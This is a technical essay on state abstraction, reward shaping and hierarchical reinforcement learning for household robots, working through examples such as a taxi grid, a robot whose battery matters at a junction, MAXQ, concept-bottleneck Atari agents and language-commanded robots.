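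So adding a true and relevant distinction doesn't necessarily help. In the example, the useful split separates position 1 from all the others, but someone who doesn't already know the values has no obvious reason to choose it.

### The same abstraction in another task

A robot that has only done five-minute jobs near its dock can ignore its battery without losing anything. If it keeps that abstraction in the junction task, a fixed rule earns 0 instead of 0.81. Nothing in its earlier experience would have shown that the battery mattered.

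Jong and Stone tried to transfer abstractions from one task to another. They used a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger in a five-by-five grid and drives to one of four marked places. The state has four variables, with 500 possible combinations of values. The destination is irrelevant until the passenger is in the taxi. They trained the taxi 25 times and used a statistical test to find states in which a variable made no difference to the best action. A simple learning program then turned the results into general rules.

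The program found the rule about the destination, but it also found some bad ones. One was to ignore how far up the map the taxi is if it's in the rightmost column with a passenger. Going left is usually best there, but not for a passenger who wants to go to the upper right corner. Another rule, which Jong and Stone label "task-specific" in their slides on the work, treats the passenger's location and destination as irrelevant at two particular squares. The layout of a map can easily produce such regularities. At four squares in the bottom middle, for instance, driving north is a best move wherever the passenger is going, but it may not be on a map with walls in other places.

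Jong and Stone then moved the taxi to ten-by-ten maps with random walls. They didn't merge the states outright, but let the taxi learn when to use each abstraction, by making it part of an option. The taxi learned much faster than one without abstractions. (In related work on subtasks, Dietterich, in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, gives five conditions under which learning with abstraction still converges.)

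Walsh and colleagues use a more cautious algorithm, which solves several source tasks and keeps every variable that was relevant in at least one of them. If there are enough source tasks and the abstraction within each belongs to one of the four stricter classes, the best abstract policy for the new task is also optimal in the task itself. They acknowledge that the chosen variables may not suffice if there are few source tasks or the new task is unusual.

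How many source tasks are enough depends on how rarely the important variables matter. If a variable matters in 5% of tasks, there is a 36% chance that it matters in none of 20 source tasks, in which case the algorithm will drop it. With 60 source tasks, the chance is still about 5%. In a home, some of the variables that rarely matter may be among the most important, such as whether a child is lying on the floor.

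### Checking an abstraction can require the solution

Four of the five classes refer to Q-values or optimal actions, which the robot doesn't know until it has solved the task. Abel and colleagues write that exact abstractions often require solving for optimal behaviour, which defeats their purpose. In their own experiments, they solved each task first and merged states afterwards to show how much merging was possible. In Jong and Stone's taxi task, each run of learning a policy took about 75,000 steps, and their test used 25 runs, or nearly 1.9 million steps. The effort is only worthwhile if the robot can reuse the abstraction in other, preferably harder, tasks, but nobody has checked the abstraction in those tasks.

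The exception is φ_model, which requires only the rewards and transition probabilities. A robot that is still learning doesn't have these either, but it can estimate them without knowing the best policy. The drawback is that exact matches are rare. Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call exact equivalence impractical. If rewards and transition probabilities match only to within ε, the bound that Abel and colleagues prove is much weaker:

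$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi_\phi}(s)\le\frac{2\varepsilon+2\gamma\varepsilon\,(|S|-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

where |S| is the number of ground states. For a task with 500 states and γ = 0.9, ε has to be below about 1 in 90,000 before the formula guarantees anything at all. The condition also involves the probability of reaching each abstract state, so we can't check one pair of states until we have decided how to merge all the others. Abel reports a proof that finding the abstraction that merges the most states is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for large tasks in general.

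Testing for irrelevance from experience can make an irrelevant variable look relevant. In one run of Q-learning on the two-room example, Jong and Stone's learner estimated the value of the second action in Room 1 as 3.00 for A and 2.60 for B, though both are really worth 3. The room then looks relevant, because A seems to be the only best action in Room 1 and B is best in Room 2. The learner had explored enough to find an optimal policy, but not enough to get every Q-value right. Jong and Stone think this is common in practice, so they compared many runs.

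Testing variables one at a time can also hide their importance. Jong and Stone point out that if a relevant variable has an exact duplicate, each copy is irrelevant as long as the other remains. A robot with two battery gauges could safely drop either one, but if it tested them separately and dropped both, it would again reach the junction without a reading of its charge.

A robot could instead start with a coarse description and add variables as it finds it needs them. McCallum's U-tree algorithm does this by checking whether different values of a variable predict different future rewards. Jong and Stone object that this check is circular, because the algorithm computes those rewards partly from its current description, and so it can't guarantee an optimal abstraction. At the junction, such a search could stall because a robot that has settled on going straight to the door always arrives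 there with an empty battery, so it collects no new evidence that a charge would make a difference.

Jong and Stone write that in most cases a human has to supply the abstraction. A person can often tell what matters in a kitchen without computing Q-values, which avoids the circularity of needing them to find an abstraction that is meant to help learn them. But people learn what matters by doing the task with a human body, which has no battery, so they may leave out the robot's battery level even when a good policy depends on it.

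## Whether an abstract representation should guide learning

At the junction, a robot that had to follow a fixed rule without a battery reading earned nothing. But a robot can use a person's description without acting on it alone. An abstraction can have three roles:

- It can replace the detailed state, so that the robot learns and acts over abstract states only.
- It can give hints, which affect what the robot tries first while it learns over the detailed state.
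- It can serve only for talking with people. The robot then uses it to understand instructions and explain itself, but learns and acts without it.

The table shows what happens at the junction if the abstraction leaves out the battery.

| Role | What the robot does | What it earns |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Goes straight to the door and gets stuck | 0 |
| Hint | Tries the door first, then learns from its battery reading to charge | 0.81 once it has learned |
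| Talking | Learns to charge first, but can't explain the detour in the person's terms | 0.81 |

This description may be harmful when used as a replacement but helpful when used to provide hints, so people who disagree about its value may both be right.

*A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2019) proposes three tests of a useful abstraction: it should make planning and learning efficient, preserve the quality of the solution, and be easy to construct. Abel wrote at the time that no single theory met all three. The tests fit best when the abstraction replaces the detailed state. An abstraction used as a hint doesn't have to preserve a good policy, because the robot still has the detailed state. One used for communication doesn't have to speed up learning, but people have to understand it. Abel's dissertation also mentions this use, giving the example of a hiker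 who benefits from telling others that trees are things you shouldn't walk into.

### Fewer states need less data

The main argument for replacement is that a robot learns faster when it has ten situations to learn about instead of ten thousand. *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control* (Asadi, Abel and Littman, 2020) gives the example of backgammon, which is manageable for a learner given a simple description of the board but intractable for one given a three-dimensional cloud of points.

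Jiang and colleagues work out when the saving is worth the lost detail. They consider a robot that estimates an abstract MDP from a fixed set of data and then follows the best policy for it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot's loss in any state is at most

$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\varepsilon_R+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)}+\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S_\phi|\,|A|}{\delta}}\right)$$

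The first two terms in the brackets are the approximation error. They depend on how far the averaged rewards (ε_R) and transition probabilities (ε_T) are from the true ones in the worst case, and more data doesn't reduce them. The last term is the estimation error. It depends on the number of abstract states |S_φ|, the number of actions |A|, and n, the number of times the rarest pair of abstract state and action appears in the data. Merging states raises n, because several ground states share their data.

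We can reduce the hallway's 40 squares to 10 states by keeping only the distance from the exit. Suppose the floor is slightly slippery on one side, so merging squares misplaces up to 5 percentage points of probability (ε_T = 0.1). There are four actions, rewards are at most 1, γ is 0.9, δ is 0.05, and the data cover all states and actions evenly. The table gives the total in the brackets.

| Steps of experience | 10 abstract states | 40 ground states |
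|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.45 + 1.21 = 1.66 | 2.65 |
| 100,000 | 0.45 + 0.38 = 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.45 + 0.12 = 0.57 | 0.26 |

The coarse description is better up to about 100,000 steps, and the detailed one is better after that. We shouldn't take the 100,000 figure literally, because the formula multiplies these totals by 200 and so gives a loss of at least 50, while no policy in this task can lose more than 10. Jiang and colleagues use the formula only as a stand-in for the actual loss when they compare abstractions.

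Nobody knows ε_R and ε_T in practice, so they propose a test. An expert supplies a coarse abstraction and a finer one that splits some of its states. The robot computes Q-values with the coarse abstraction, then uses its data to recompute each value one step ahead over the finer states. If the largest difference between the original and recomputed values is more than twice the estimation error of the finer abstraction, the robot switches to the finer one. Even if neither abstraction is perfect, the resulting bound on the robot's loss is close to the bound for the better one, up to a factor that grows with 1/(1 − γ).

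So a person's rough description can be the right one for a robot's first weeks but not a year later. But the test can't show that the battery matters if neither candidate includes it. It also assumes that the data cover every state and action.

### From small tasks to large ones

A small description may also help a robot apply what it learned in a small task to a larger one. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) study this in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, using the children's game of hot and cold. An agent moves up, down, left or right on an endless grid. It never sees its position, only "warm" if its last move took it closer to the goal and "cold" if it didn't. The abstraction keeps only the agent's last few moves and signals.

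The researchers computed a policy from starting points within three steps of the goal and tested it from 50 steps away. When the agent remembered only one or two steps, it made many mistakes because it could infer little about the goal's direction from so short a history. Remembering four steps worked much better. With longer histories, mistakes increased again because the agent often encountered histories that had never occurred near the goal. Each step has eight possible combinations of move and signal, so there are up to 4,096 four-step histories but nearly 17 million eight-step ones.

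Mustakim and Lehnert also prove a bound on the loss in the larger task, with one term for approximation error and another for error from differences between training and testing. A finer description lowers the approximation error but makes it more likely that the test will involve abstract states the agent hardly saw in training. This adds to the argument about data, because even unlimited experience of the small task wouldn't fill those gaps.

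They take their analysis to suggest that this kind of generalization requires a small set of abstract states, but their examples show only that such a set can be sufficient. The agent's policy was a lookup table that chose at random when it had no entry for a history. A learner that could recognise similar histories might cope with longer ones. The researchers also enumerated the possible histories rather than having an agent learn by trial and error, and they leave learning such an abstraction to future work.

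The larger task also has to follow the same rules as the smaller one. In the second example, a sign at the start shows whether the agent should go left or right, and three abstract states are enough to reach the goal from any distance. An agent trained with only one of the signs would still fail on the other. Similarly, a household robot that learned to plan in terms of rooms and doors in a small flat might do well in a large house, unless the trips there are long enough to drain its battery.

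### Whose effort it saves

Fewer states can mean less work for people. Someone who labels the best action for every state in the hallway needs 10 labels instead of 40. But somebody has to design the abstraction first, and for one short task this may take longer than labelling all 40 squares.

Asadi and colleagues let the learner design the abstraction. Their method takes examples of good behaviour in several training tasks and groups states in which the same actions are best. One test had four tasks, each with the goal in a different corner. The method learned the grouping from three of them, and Q-learning then used it in the fourth. They report that a simple table of Q-values was enough to learn efficiently in tasks with continuous states.

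This grouping resembles φ_π*, the loosest class of abstraction, which made Q-learning fail in the two-room example. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge the risk but say the failure didn't occur in their experiments. With this method, a person doesn't have to name the abstract states, but it needs a good policy for every training task, and people may have no words for the groups it finds.

### The Bitter Lesson

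Human abstractions can omit information that a good policy needs, and they can be wrong. Both problems are serious if the abstraction permanently replaces the detailed state. They are less serious if the robot can switch to a finer description once it has enough data, or if it treats the person's concepts as hints that it can overrule based on experience.

Sutton (2019) makes a more general objection in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which always helps at first but later holds back progress. As computation gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, overtake the hand-built ones. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed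 the same course about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. He describes a similar pattern in speech recognition and computer vision.

On Sutton's account, a robot builder who supplies features such as "closeness to the laptop" will get good results at first but regret it later. Large vision-language-action models fit this account fairly well, since they learn their own embeddings from large amounts of data.

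But Sutton accepts abstraction as long as people don't design it. He says that AI systems must find good approximations, and that "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us". An abstraction that a robot learns from earlier tasks is compatible with this. Mustakim and Lehnert cite later work by Javed and Sutton, who argue that the world is often far too large for an agent to represent exactly, so the agent has to use a simpler representation.

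His argument also assumes that computation is the scarce resource. A Go program can play against itself as often as its owners can pay for, but a robot learning to hold a mug can't make a million failed attempts with real mugs, and its owner's time doesn't become more plentiful every year as computation does. A good simulator weakens this reply, but it doesn't remove another difference between games and homes. A chess program is given a definition of winning, whereas a household robot has to find out what its owner wants. The robot may find a better way to carry a mug through search, but it has to learn from the owner whether it may carry the mug over the laptop, and the owner will express that preference in their own concepts.

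We should therefore expect human concepts to remain useful for telling robots what to do. Sutton's examples are better evidence against limiting robots to those concepts when they work out how to do a task.

### Why a good representation may not be enough

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that a robot with an excellent representation, whoever designed it, may still need an impractical amount of experience. In their setting, a task lasts H steps and the total reward is between 0 and 1. The representation gives d numbers for each situation and action, and the robot estimates Q-values as weighted sums of them. Even if, for every policy, some weighted sum predicts the Q-values to within about √(H/d), the number of attempts the robot needs can grow exponentially with H. With H = 20 and d = 2,000, this error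 is 0.1, ignoring a constant factor.

The result holds even if the robot knows exactly what each action does. For example, a robot might have to turn left or right 20 times in a building, with a reward behind one of the 1,048,576 final doors. A map doesn't help, because it doesn't show where the reward is. The representation can be good in the sense that some set of weights would single out the right door, whichever it is. But the robot doesn't know those weights, and finding one room empty rules out little more than that room. On average, the robot will have to open about half a million doors.

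Du and colleagues say that almost any way of extracting features has some task that is hard in this way. The locked house, with its single reward at the end, is a similar problem on a smaller scale.

The result is about the worst case, and a kitchen usually provides more clues. The paper also lists conditions under which learning is efficient. In one, weighted sums predict the optimal Q-values exactly and actions have no random effects. In another, the robot can start from the kinds of situation a good policy would visit. The proofs also imply an exponential gap between reinforcement learning and imitation learning, so a person who shows the robot the way to the right door can save it most of the search. The result is therefore a reason to combine a representation with guidance about where to look, such as a hint.

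### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

The obvious hint is extra reward for progress, but it can backfire, like steady encouragement for Sophie. Suppose the locked house has a reward of 1 at the destination, and someone adds 0.5 each time the robot picks up a key. With γ = 0.9, a robot that keeps picking up the key and dropping it again collects 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.6, which is more than it would get by going through the door to the destination.

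Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. It starts from a potential Φ, a number for each state that expresses how promising the state looks. When the robot moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

If holding a key has a potential of 1 and not holding one has a potential of 0, picking up the key gives a reward of 0.9 and dropping it gives a penalty of 1. The drop happens a step later, so its penalty is discounted to 0.9 and the two cancel.

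The same thing happens over any sequence of states. Each potential along the way enters the discounted sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the task goes on forever, γⁿ approaches zero and the sum is −Φ(s₀), whatever the robot does. Every policy's value from a given starting state changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other form of extra reward has this guarantee unless we know more about the task.

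The guarantee holds for any potential, good or bad, so the remaining problem is to find a helpful one. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, first solve an abstract version of the task and then use its values:

$$\Phi(s)=V^*_{\text{abstract}}(\phi(s))$$

Suppose the person describes the locked house as three actions: pick up a key, open the door, go to the destination. In this abstract task, the robot's situation is worth 0.81 without a key, 0.9 with one and 1 inside the door. In the detailed task, the robot now receives a penalty of 0.081 (0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81) for every step that leaves it without a key, but no penalty for the step that picks one up. The robot can learn that picking up a key is a good idea long before it first reaches the destination.

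Cipollone and colleagues tested this in simulated grids. In a four-room map, all the methods they compared learned fairly easily. In an eight-room map, ordinary Q-learning didn't find a good policy in reasonable time, but Q-learning with hints from a room-level map did, even counting the time spent learning the abstract task. Hints also helped in a simulated task with continuous robot movements, where the robot had to visit two rooms in order, enter if the door was open and interact with anyone inside. They haven't yet tried the method on a physical robot with real perception.

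### When the hint is bad

Robots usually practise in episodes of limited length, where the guarantee can fail because the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't shrink to zero. In the person's version of the junction example, which ignores the battery, the junction has a potential of 0.9 and the door has a potential of 1. Once the robot is through the door, the potential is 0 because no reward remains. Suppose an episode ends when the robot gets through the door or gets stuck there.

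| Behaviour | Original reward | With hints | With hints, final potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the door | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Charger, then door | 0.81 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

With the hints, getting stuck scores higher than finishing the job, because the robot keeps its credit for having reached the door. Setting the final potential to zero restores the difference of 0.81. But then every episode that misses the goal has the same total, however close the robot came, and Cipollone and colleagues found that the hints helped noticeably less.

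They therefore keep the final potential and run two learners on the same experience. The first learns from the rewards with hints and chooses the actions, while the second learns from the original rewards. The second learner eventually finds the optimal policy, as long as the first always has some chance of trying every action. At the junction this could take a while, because the first learner would prefer going straight to the door and would visit the charger only when exploring at random.

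A bad hint can slow learning even where the guarantee holds. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one whose Q-value estimates are initially raised by the potential. The hint therefore acts as a first guess, which the robot has to unlearn if it's wrong.

Suppose the robot is at the locked door with a blue key. It has already found that going back for the red key is worth 0.5, but because of the hint, its estimate for trying the blue key is still 0.9. If it tries the blue key, nothing happens and it's still at the door. Q-learning then moves the estimate towards the discounted value of the next action it rates highest, which is trying the blue key again, worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With a learning rate of 30%, as in the Sophie experiment, each failure lowers the estimate by only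 3%, so the robot tries the blue key 20 times before it goes back for the red one.

Cipollone and colleagues tested wrong hints by adding one passage, and then a second, to the room-level map that the actual grid didn't have. Larger errors slowed learning more, but the robot still learned the right policy and did better than without hints. These errors are only a mild test of human descriptions, because both maps still included the robot's location, which was what mattered, and didn't leave out anything else the task depended on, such as the robot's battery. In one comparison that used a person's incomplete description of a task, extra rewards for reaching landmarks failed.

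### Agents that act through named concepts

Replacing the detailed state with human concepts has another possible advantage, which is that people can check the robot's reasons. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this in Atari video games with agents called SCoBots. A SCoBot chooses its actions in stages:

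1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. Fixed functions compute relations from these, such as the distance between two objects or an object's speed.
3. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from the results. The researchers then convert it into a decision tree, which people can read.

This design is called a concept bottleneck, because whatever the named concepts leave out can't affect the action.

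In nine Atari games, SCoBots scored about as well as ordinary deep networks that learned from the images, or better. The researchers trained every agent on 20 million frames and averaged the scores over three runs. Using named concepts therefore doesn't have to reduce performance, but the comparison favoured SCoBots. They got their lists of objects from an existing tool, so they didn't have to learn to detect objects themselves. People also guided them, for example by removing concepts that seemed irrelevant to a game. A kitchen contains far more things that might matter than an Atari game, which has only a few clearly outlined objects. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes a later version, also for Atari games, whose components learn without labelled examples.

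The concepts also exposed a mistake that Delfosse and colleagues say nobody had noticed. In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent always follows the ball, so an agent can play well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and deep networks learned to do this. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, a network that had scored highly couldn't catch the ball. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision, had suggested that it was playing for sensible reasons.

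With a SCoBot, a person can see that the agent's decision depends on the distance to the opponent's paddle and can remove that concept. The agent then has to rely on the ball, which fixed the problem. Removing information helped here because the person knew that the paddle's position was only a stand-in for the ball's.

People can also reward or penalise a SCoBot in proportion to a concept, such as its distance from the ball. These rewards generally don't have the potential-based form, so they can change which policy is best. That's a danger if the game's score is the right goal, but it can be the purpose if the score rewards something the designers didn't intend. Potential-based hints wouldn't correct that mistake, because they're guaranteed not to change which policy is best. In the game Kangaroo, guided SCoBots completed the level as intended in every evaluation.

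The importance maps point to a weakness of using an abstraction only for communication. A robot that learns over the detailed state can keep its full performance and still describe its behaviour in a person's terms, but the description may be wrong about why it acts. A Pong-playing agent might report that it's moving to meet the ball when it's following the other paddle. This may not matter to someone who only wants to give instructions, but checking the robot's reasons requires its decisions to depend on the concepts it names. At the junction, those concepts would have to include the battery.

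## Hierarchical reinforcement learning and subtasks people can name

An Atari agent that acts through named concepts needs a name for everything that might affect its next move. People who teach robots name far fewer things, and many of these are steps, such as getting the red key, charging, or opening the door. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone reading about going through a door may think of taking out a key, putting it in the lock and turning the handle, but not of each small hand movement.

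Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a task in the same way, with a high level that chooses subtasks and a low level that learns to carry them out. The person and the robot have to divide the task into the same subtasks, but within each one the robot can use its joint angles, camera images and battery reading in full detail, even if the person never thinks about them.

### Actions that last many moves

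Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call a reusable step an option. An option has three parts: a set of states in which the robot may start it, a policy that chooses the robot's actions while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. Their option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops once the door is open. A policy for docking with a charger might work only when the charger is in view, so the docking option can start only in those states. It stops when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger.

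An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step, so the high level can choose among options and single actions in the same way. It can also learn by Q-learning, with a small change to allow for the time each option takes:

$$Q(s,o)\leftarrow Q(s,o)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma^{k}\max_{o'}Q(s',o')-Q(s,o)\Big]$$

Here r is the discounted reward the robot collected during option o, k is the number of steps the option took, s′ is the state where it stopped, and α is the learning rate. If opening the door takes ten steps, earns no reward and leaves the robot in a state with a value of 0.5, then with γ = 0.9 the estimate moves towards 0.9¹⁰ × 0.5, or about 0.17.

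Options can speed up learning because they shorten the path to the reward. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich explains that information about a reward has to travel backwards along the path that led to it. Suppose each of the four steps in the locked house takes ten moves. When the robot first reaches the destination, basic Q-learning over single moves raises only the estimate for the last move. Each further success along the same path raises the estimate for the move before, so it takes 40 successes to reach the first move, compared with four if each step is an option.

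This assumes that the robot can already carry out the steps and that they are the right ones. If the high level can also choose single moves, the robot will still find the best policy eventually, but Dietterich cites work suggesting that options can slow learning.

Steps in a fixed order also give the robot a simple memory. Sutton and colleagues note that when one option follows another, the robot's next action depends on both its current state and the option it is carrying out. At the junction, a single option that takes the robot to the charger and then to the door therefore works as well as the one bit of memory did. Someone who thinks of charging can teach the robot this option by saying "charge, then go to the door".

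### How MAXQ splits up a task

A simple option needs a complete policy, which someone has to write or demonstrate. People who name a step often say only what finishing it means, as in "get the passenger". MAXQ, Dietterich's method, works with steps of this kind. For each subtask, the programmer supplies:

- a condition for when it ends
- the actions and smaller subtasks it may use
- a pseudo-reward, which is an extra score that counts only during learning and rates the states in which the subtask can end.

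The robot then learns how to carry out each subtask.

Dietterich's main example is the taxi task that Jong and Stone also used. The taxi receives a reward of −1 for each action, 20 for delivering the passenger, and −10 for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place. The whole task, Root, consists of two subtasks. In Get, the taxi drives to the passenger and picks them up, and in Put, it drives to the destination and drops them off. Both use a smaller subtask, Navigate, in which the taxi drives to one of the four marked places, so it only has to learn how to drive once.

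MAXQ computes the value of doing a as part of subtask i from two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a)=V(a,s)+C(i,s,a)$$

V(a, s) is the expected reward while the taxi carries out a, and C(i, s, a) is the expected reward from then until subtask i is finished. If a is a subtask, V(a, s) splits in the same way, and so on down to single moves.

Suppose the passenger is one square north of the taxi and the drive to the destination takes seven moves. With one move to reach the passenger, one action to pick them up and one to put them down, the trip costs 10 and earns 20, so it is worth 10. MAXQ stores this value in four parts:

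| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Moving one square north | −1 |
| Finishing Navigate after that move | 0 |
| Finishing Get after arriving (the pickup) | −1 |
| Finishing the whole task after the pickup | 12 |

### What each subtask can ignore

Splitting a task into subtasks can increase the number of values the robot has to store. Ordinary Q-learning stores 3,000 values for the taxi task, one for each of six actions in each of 500 states. MAXQ stores 14,000 if every subtask uses the full state, but only 632 if each subtask ignores the variables it doesn't need.

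| Part of the task | Values with the full state | Values with abstraction | What it mainly ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for single actions | 3,000 | 8 | Everything except whether a pickup or drop-off is allowed |
| Navigate | 8,000 | 400 | Where the passenger is and wants to go |
| Get | 1,000 | 104 | The passenger's destination |
| Put | 1,000 | 104 | Where the passenger got in |
| Root | 1,000 | 16 | Where the taxi is |

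These omissions meet Dietterich's five conditions, so learning still converges. Navigate can omit the passenger because the passenger doesn't affect driving. Root's estimate of what happens after Get can omit the taxi's starting point because Get always ends at the passenger's location. This second kind of omission generally fails with discounting, since a longer drive to the passenger delays every later reward.

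The Get subtask can ignore the destination because, as in Jong and Stone's experiments, the destination doesn't matter until the passenger is in the taxi. A single abstraction for the whole task would have to include the destination throughout.

In a harder version of the taxi task, some moves send the taxi sideways, and 30% of the time the passenger chooses a new destination just after setting off. With the hierarchy, the taxi started better because it never tried to drop off a passenger it hadn't picked up. MAXQ with abstraction took about 40,000 steps to reach the best policy its hierarchy allows, and Q-learning took about twice as long to do as well. Without abstraction, MAXQ was slower than Q-learning. In a maze with landmarks, MAXQ with abstraction also learned faster than Q-learning, by a factor of about three, and MAXQ without it was much slower.

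A third task, a maze of hallways, had no irrelevant variables to leave out. MAXQ still learned about ten times faster than Q-learning, although it stored 52,043 values and Q-learning needed fewer than 16,704. This comparison is harder to interpret because the two methods explored differently. The programmer also built a lot of advice into the subtasks, such as following a wall to its end.

Dietterich also considers a taxi with a fuel tank. Each move uses one unit of fuel, and running out brings a penalty of 20 and ends the trip. Every subtask has to keep track of fuel, even though Root decides when to refuel, because the penalty arrives while the taxi is driving and Navigate can't predict it without the fuel level.

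The programmer can fix this by assigning the fuel penalty to Root and the penalty for each move to Navigate, which can then ignore fuel again. Dietterich expects this to be easy in most tasks. It would be harder for the person who described the locked house, because they would have to know about the battery before deciding which step should deal with it.

### The nearest door

A policy made of sensible steps can still be poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has to leave a room and reach a charger in the next one. The lower door is 3 moves away and the upper door is 5. The charger is another 10 moves from the lower door, but only 2 from the upper door. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and the subtask "leave the room" ends at either door.

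A robot that learns to leave the room in as few moves as possible will use the lower door and make 13 moves in total, counting those after it leaves. It would need 7 if it used the upper door. Dietterich calls the 13-move policy recursively optimal because the policy for each subtask is the best one given the policies for the subtasks below it, ignoring what happens after the subtask ends. The 7-move policy is hierarchically optimal because no other policy that fits the hierarchy gets more reward.

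MAXQ learns a recursively optimal policy. The programmer can improve this policy by setting the pseudo-rewards to match the rest of the journey, with −2 for the upper door and −10 for the lower, so that the robot uses the upper door. But these pseudo-rewards do harm if someone moves the charger.

| Where the charger is | Moves if both doors count the same | Moves with the pseudo-rewards | Fewest possible |
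|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves from the upper door, 10 from the lower | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 moves from the upper door, 2 from the lower | 5 | 15 | 5 |

To do well in both cases, "leave the room" would have to take the charger's location into account, so the robot couldn't reuse one way of leaving the room for every errand. Dietterich sees a direct trade-off here. He favours subtasks that ignore what comes next because they make learning much faster, and suggests relaxing this where necessary.

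Naming the steps more precisely also helps. If "leave by the upper door" and "leave by the lower door" are separate subtasks, the high-level policy can choose between them, and neither subtask depends on where the charger is. People rarely have to be this specific with each other, because the listener will think ahead and pick the right door.

A natural description of a subtask can keep a robot from ever reaching its goal. Dietterich imagines a programmer who says that the subtask in the second room ends when the robot reaches its goal or leaves the room. If the robot can go back through the doors, leaving will usually be easier than reaching the goal, so it returns to the first room, leaves that one, and goes back and forth forever.

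Some good policies don't fit the hierarchy. When the taxi's passenger changes their mind, the taxi should change course immediately, but Navigate keeps driving to the old destination. Dietterich's solution is to let the taxi gradually switch to reconsidering its choices at every level after each move. This led to optimal performance in the taxi task, but in the maze with landmarks, the robot still took about one move more than necessary on average.

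### Steps from people and symbols from skills

In these examples, a programmer chose the steps. A robot can also build a high-level description from what it is already able to do, without anyone designing the symbols in advance. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) start with a robot that has a set of high-level actions and construct symbols for evaluating plans made of those actions. *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, by the same researchers, shows that symbols for when each action is possible and what it changes are both necessary and sufficient for this.

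In the simplest case, a symbol stands for a set of states. In *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning*, it stands for a probability distribution, which lets the robot compute how likely a plan is to succeed.

Suppose the robot in the locked house had such symbols. One would stand for the states from which it can walk to the destination. In all of these states the battery has enough charge, because otherwise the robot would stop on the way. Battery charge would therefore be part of the robot's description even if no person had thought of it. The colour of the key would be too, because the robot can unlock the door only when it holds the red key. The person's fluent "has a key" also covers states in which the robot holds only a key of another colour.

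People may not understand these symbols, because the proofs concern planning and don't require a symbol to match a human concept. One symbol might stand for all the states in which the gripper is close to the knob, the wrist is at a certain angle and the battery is at least a third full. People could still call it "whenever the robot can open the door", but that explains only what the symbol is for, not how to make it true, and it works only if people have a name for the skill. Tucker and colleagues' test, in which people and networks interpret each other's codes, would be one way to check how much people understand.

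The symbols may also be of little use in other tasks, because they are tied to the task in which the robot learned them. *Learning Portable Representations* identifies this as a major shortcoming of the 2018 method. Vereecken and colleagues try to make skills reusable by describing each situation through predictions about outcomes. Outcomes here are features of the environment that affect reward and don't depend on the task. For example, a robot might predict that it will touch a door if it moves forward twice. This prediction can be the same in two houses even though the robot's coordinates differ.

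In their experiments between 2018 and 2021, agents learned skills of this kind from demonstrations and then learned new tasks considerably faster. A person could probably understand a single prediction more easily than a set of coordinates, though a long list of predictions might be just as hard to read.

Reusing a skill also requires someone to decide which details to ignore. Vereecken and colleagues describe opening a door as a skill that doesn't depend on the colour of the door or the shape of the key. That may be reasonable for a general skill, but a robot that ignored the differences between keys would often pick up the wrong one in the locked house.

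### Robots that take their steps in words

In some recent robots, the high level passes its choices to the low level in ordinary words. *RT-H* (2024) uses one model in two stages. Given a task, the model first outputs a motion in words, such as "move the arm forward", and then predicts the robot's action from the task and that motion. These motions are much smaller than the steps people usually name when they describe a task.

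*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) uses two models and somewhat longer steps. The high-level model receives camera images and whatever the person has said, for example "can you make me a vegetarian sandwich?" It outputs a short command, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". The low-level model turns this command, the images and the robot's joint positions into movements. The high-level model chooses a new command every second and whenever the person says something. A correction like "that's not trash" can therefore take effect while the robot is still holding the object, and the images help the robot identify what "that" refers to.

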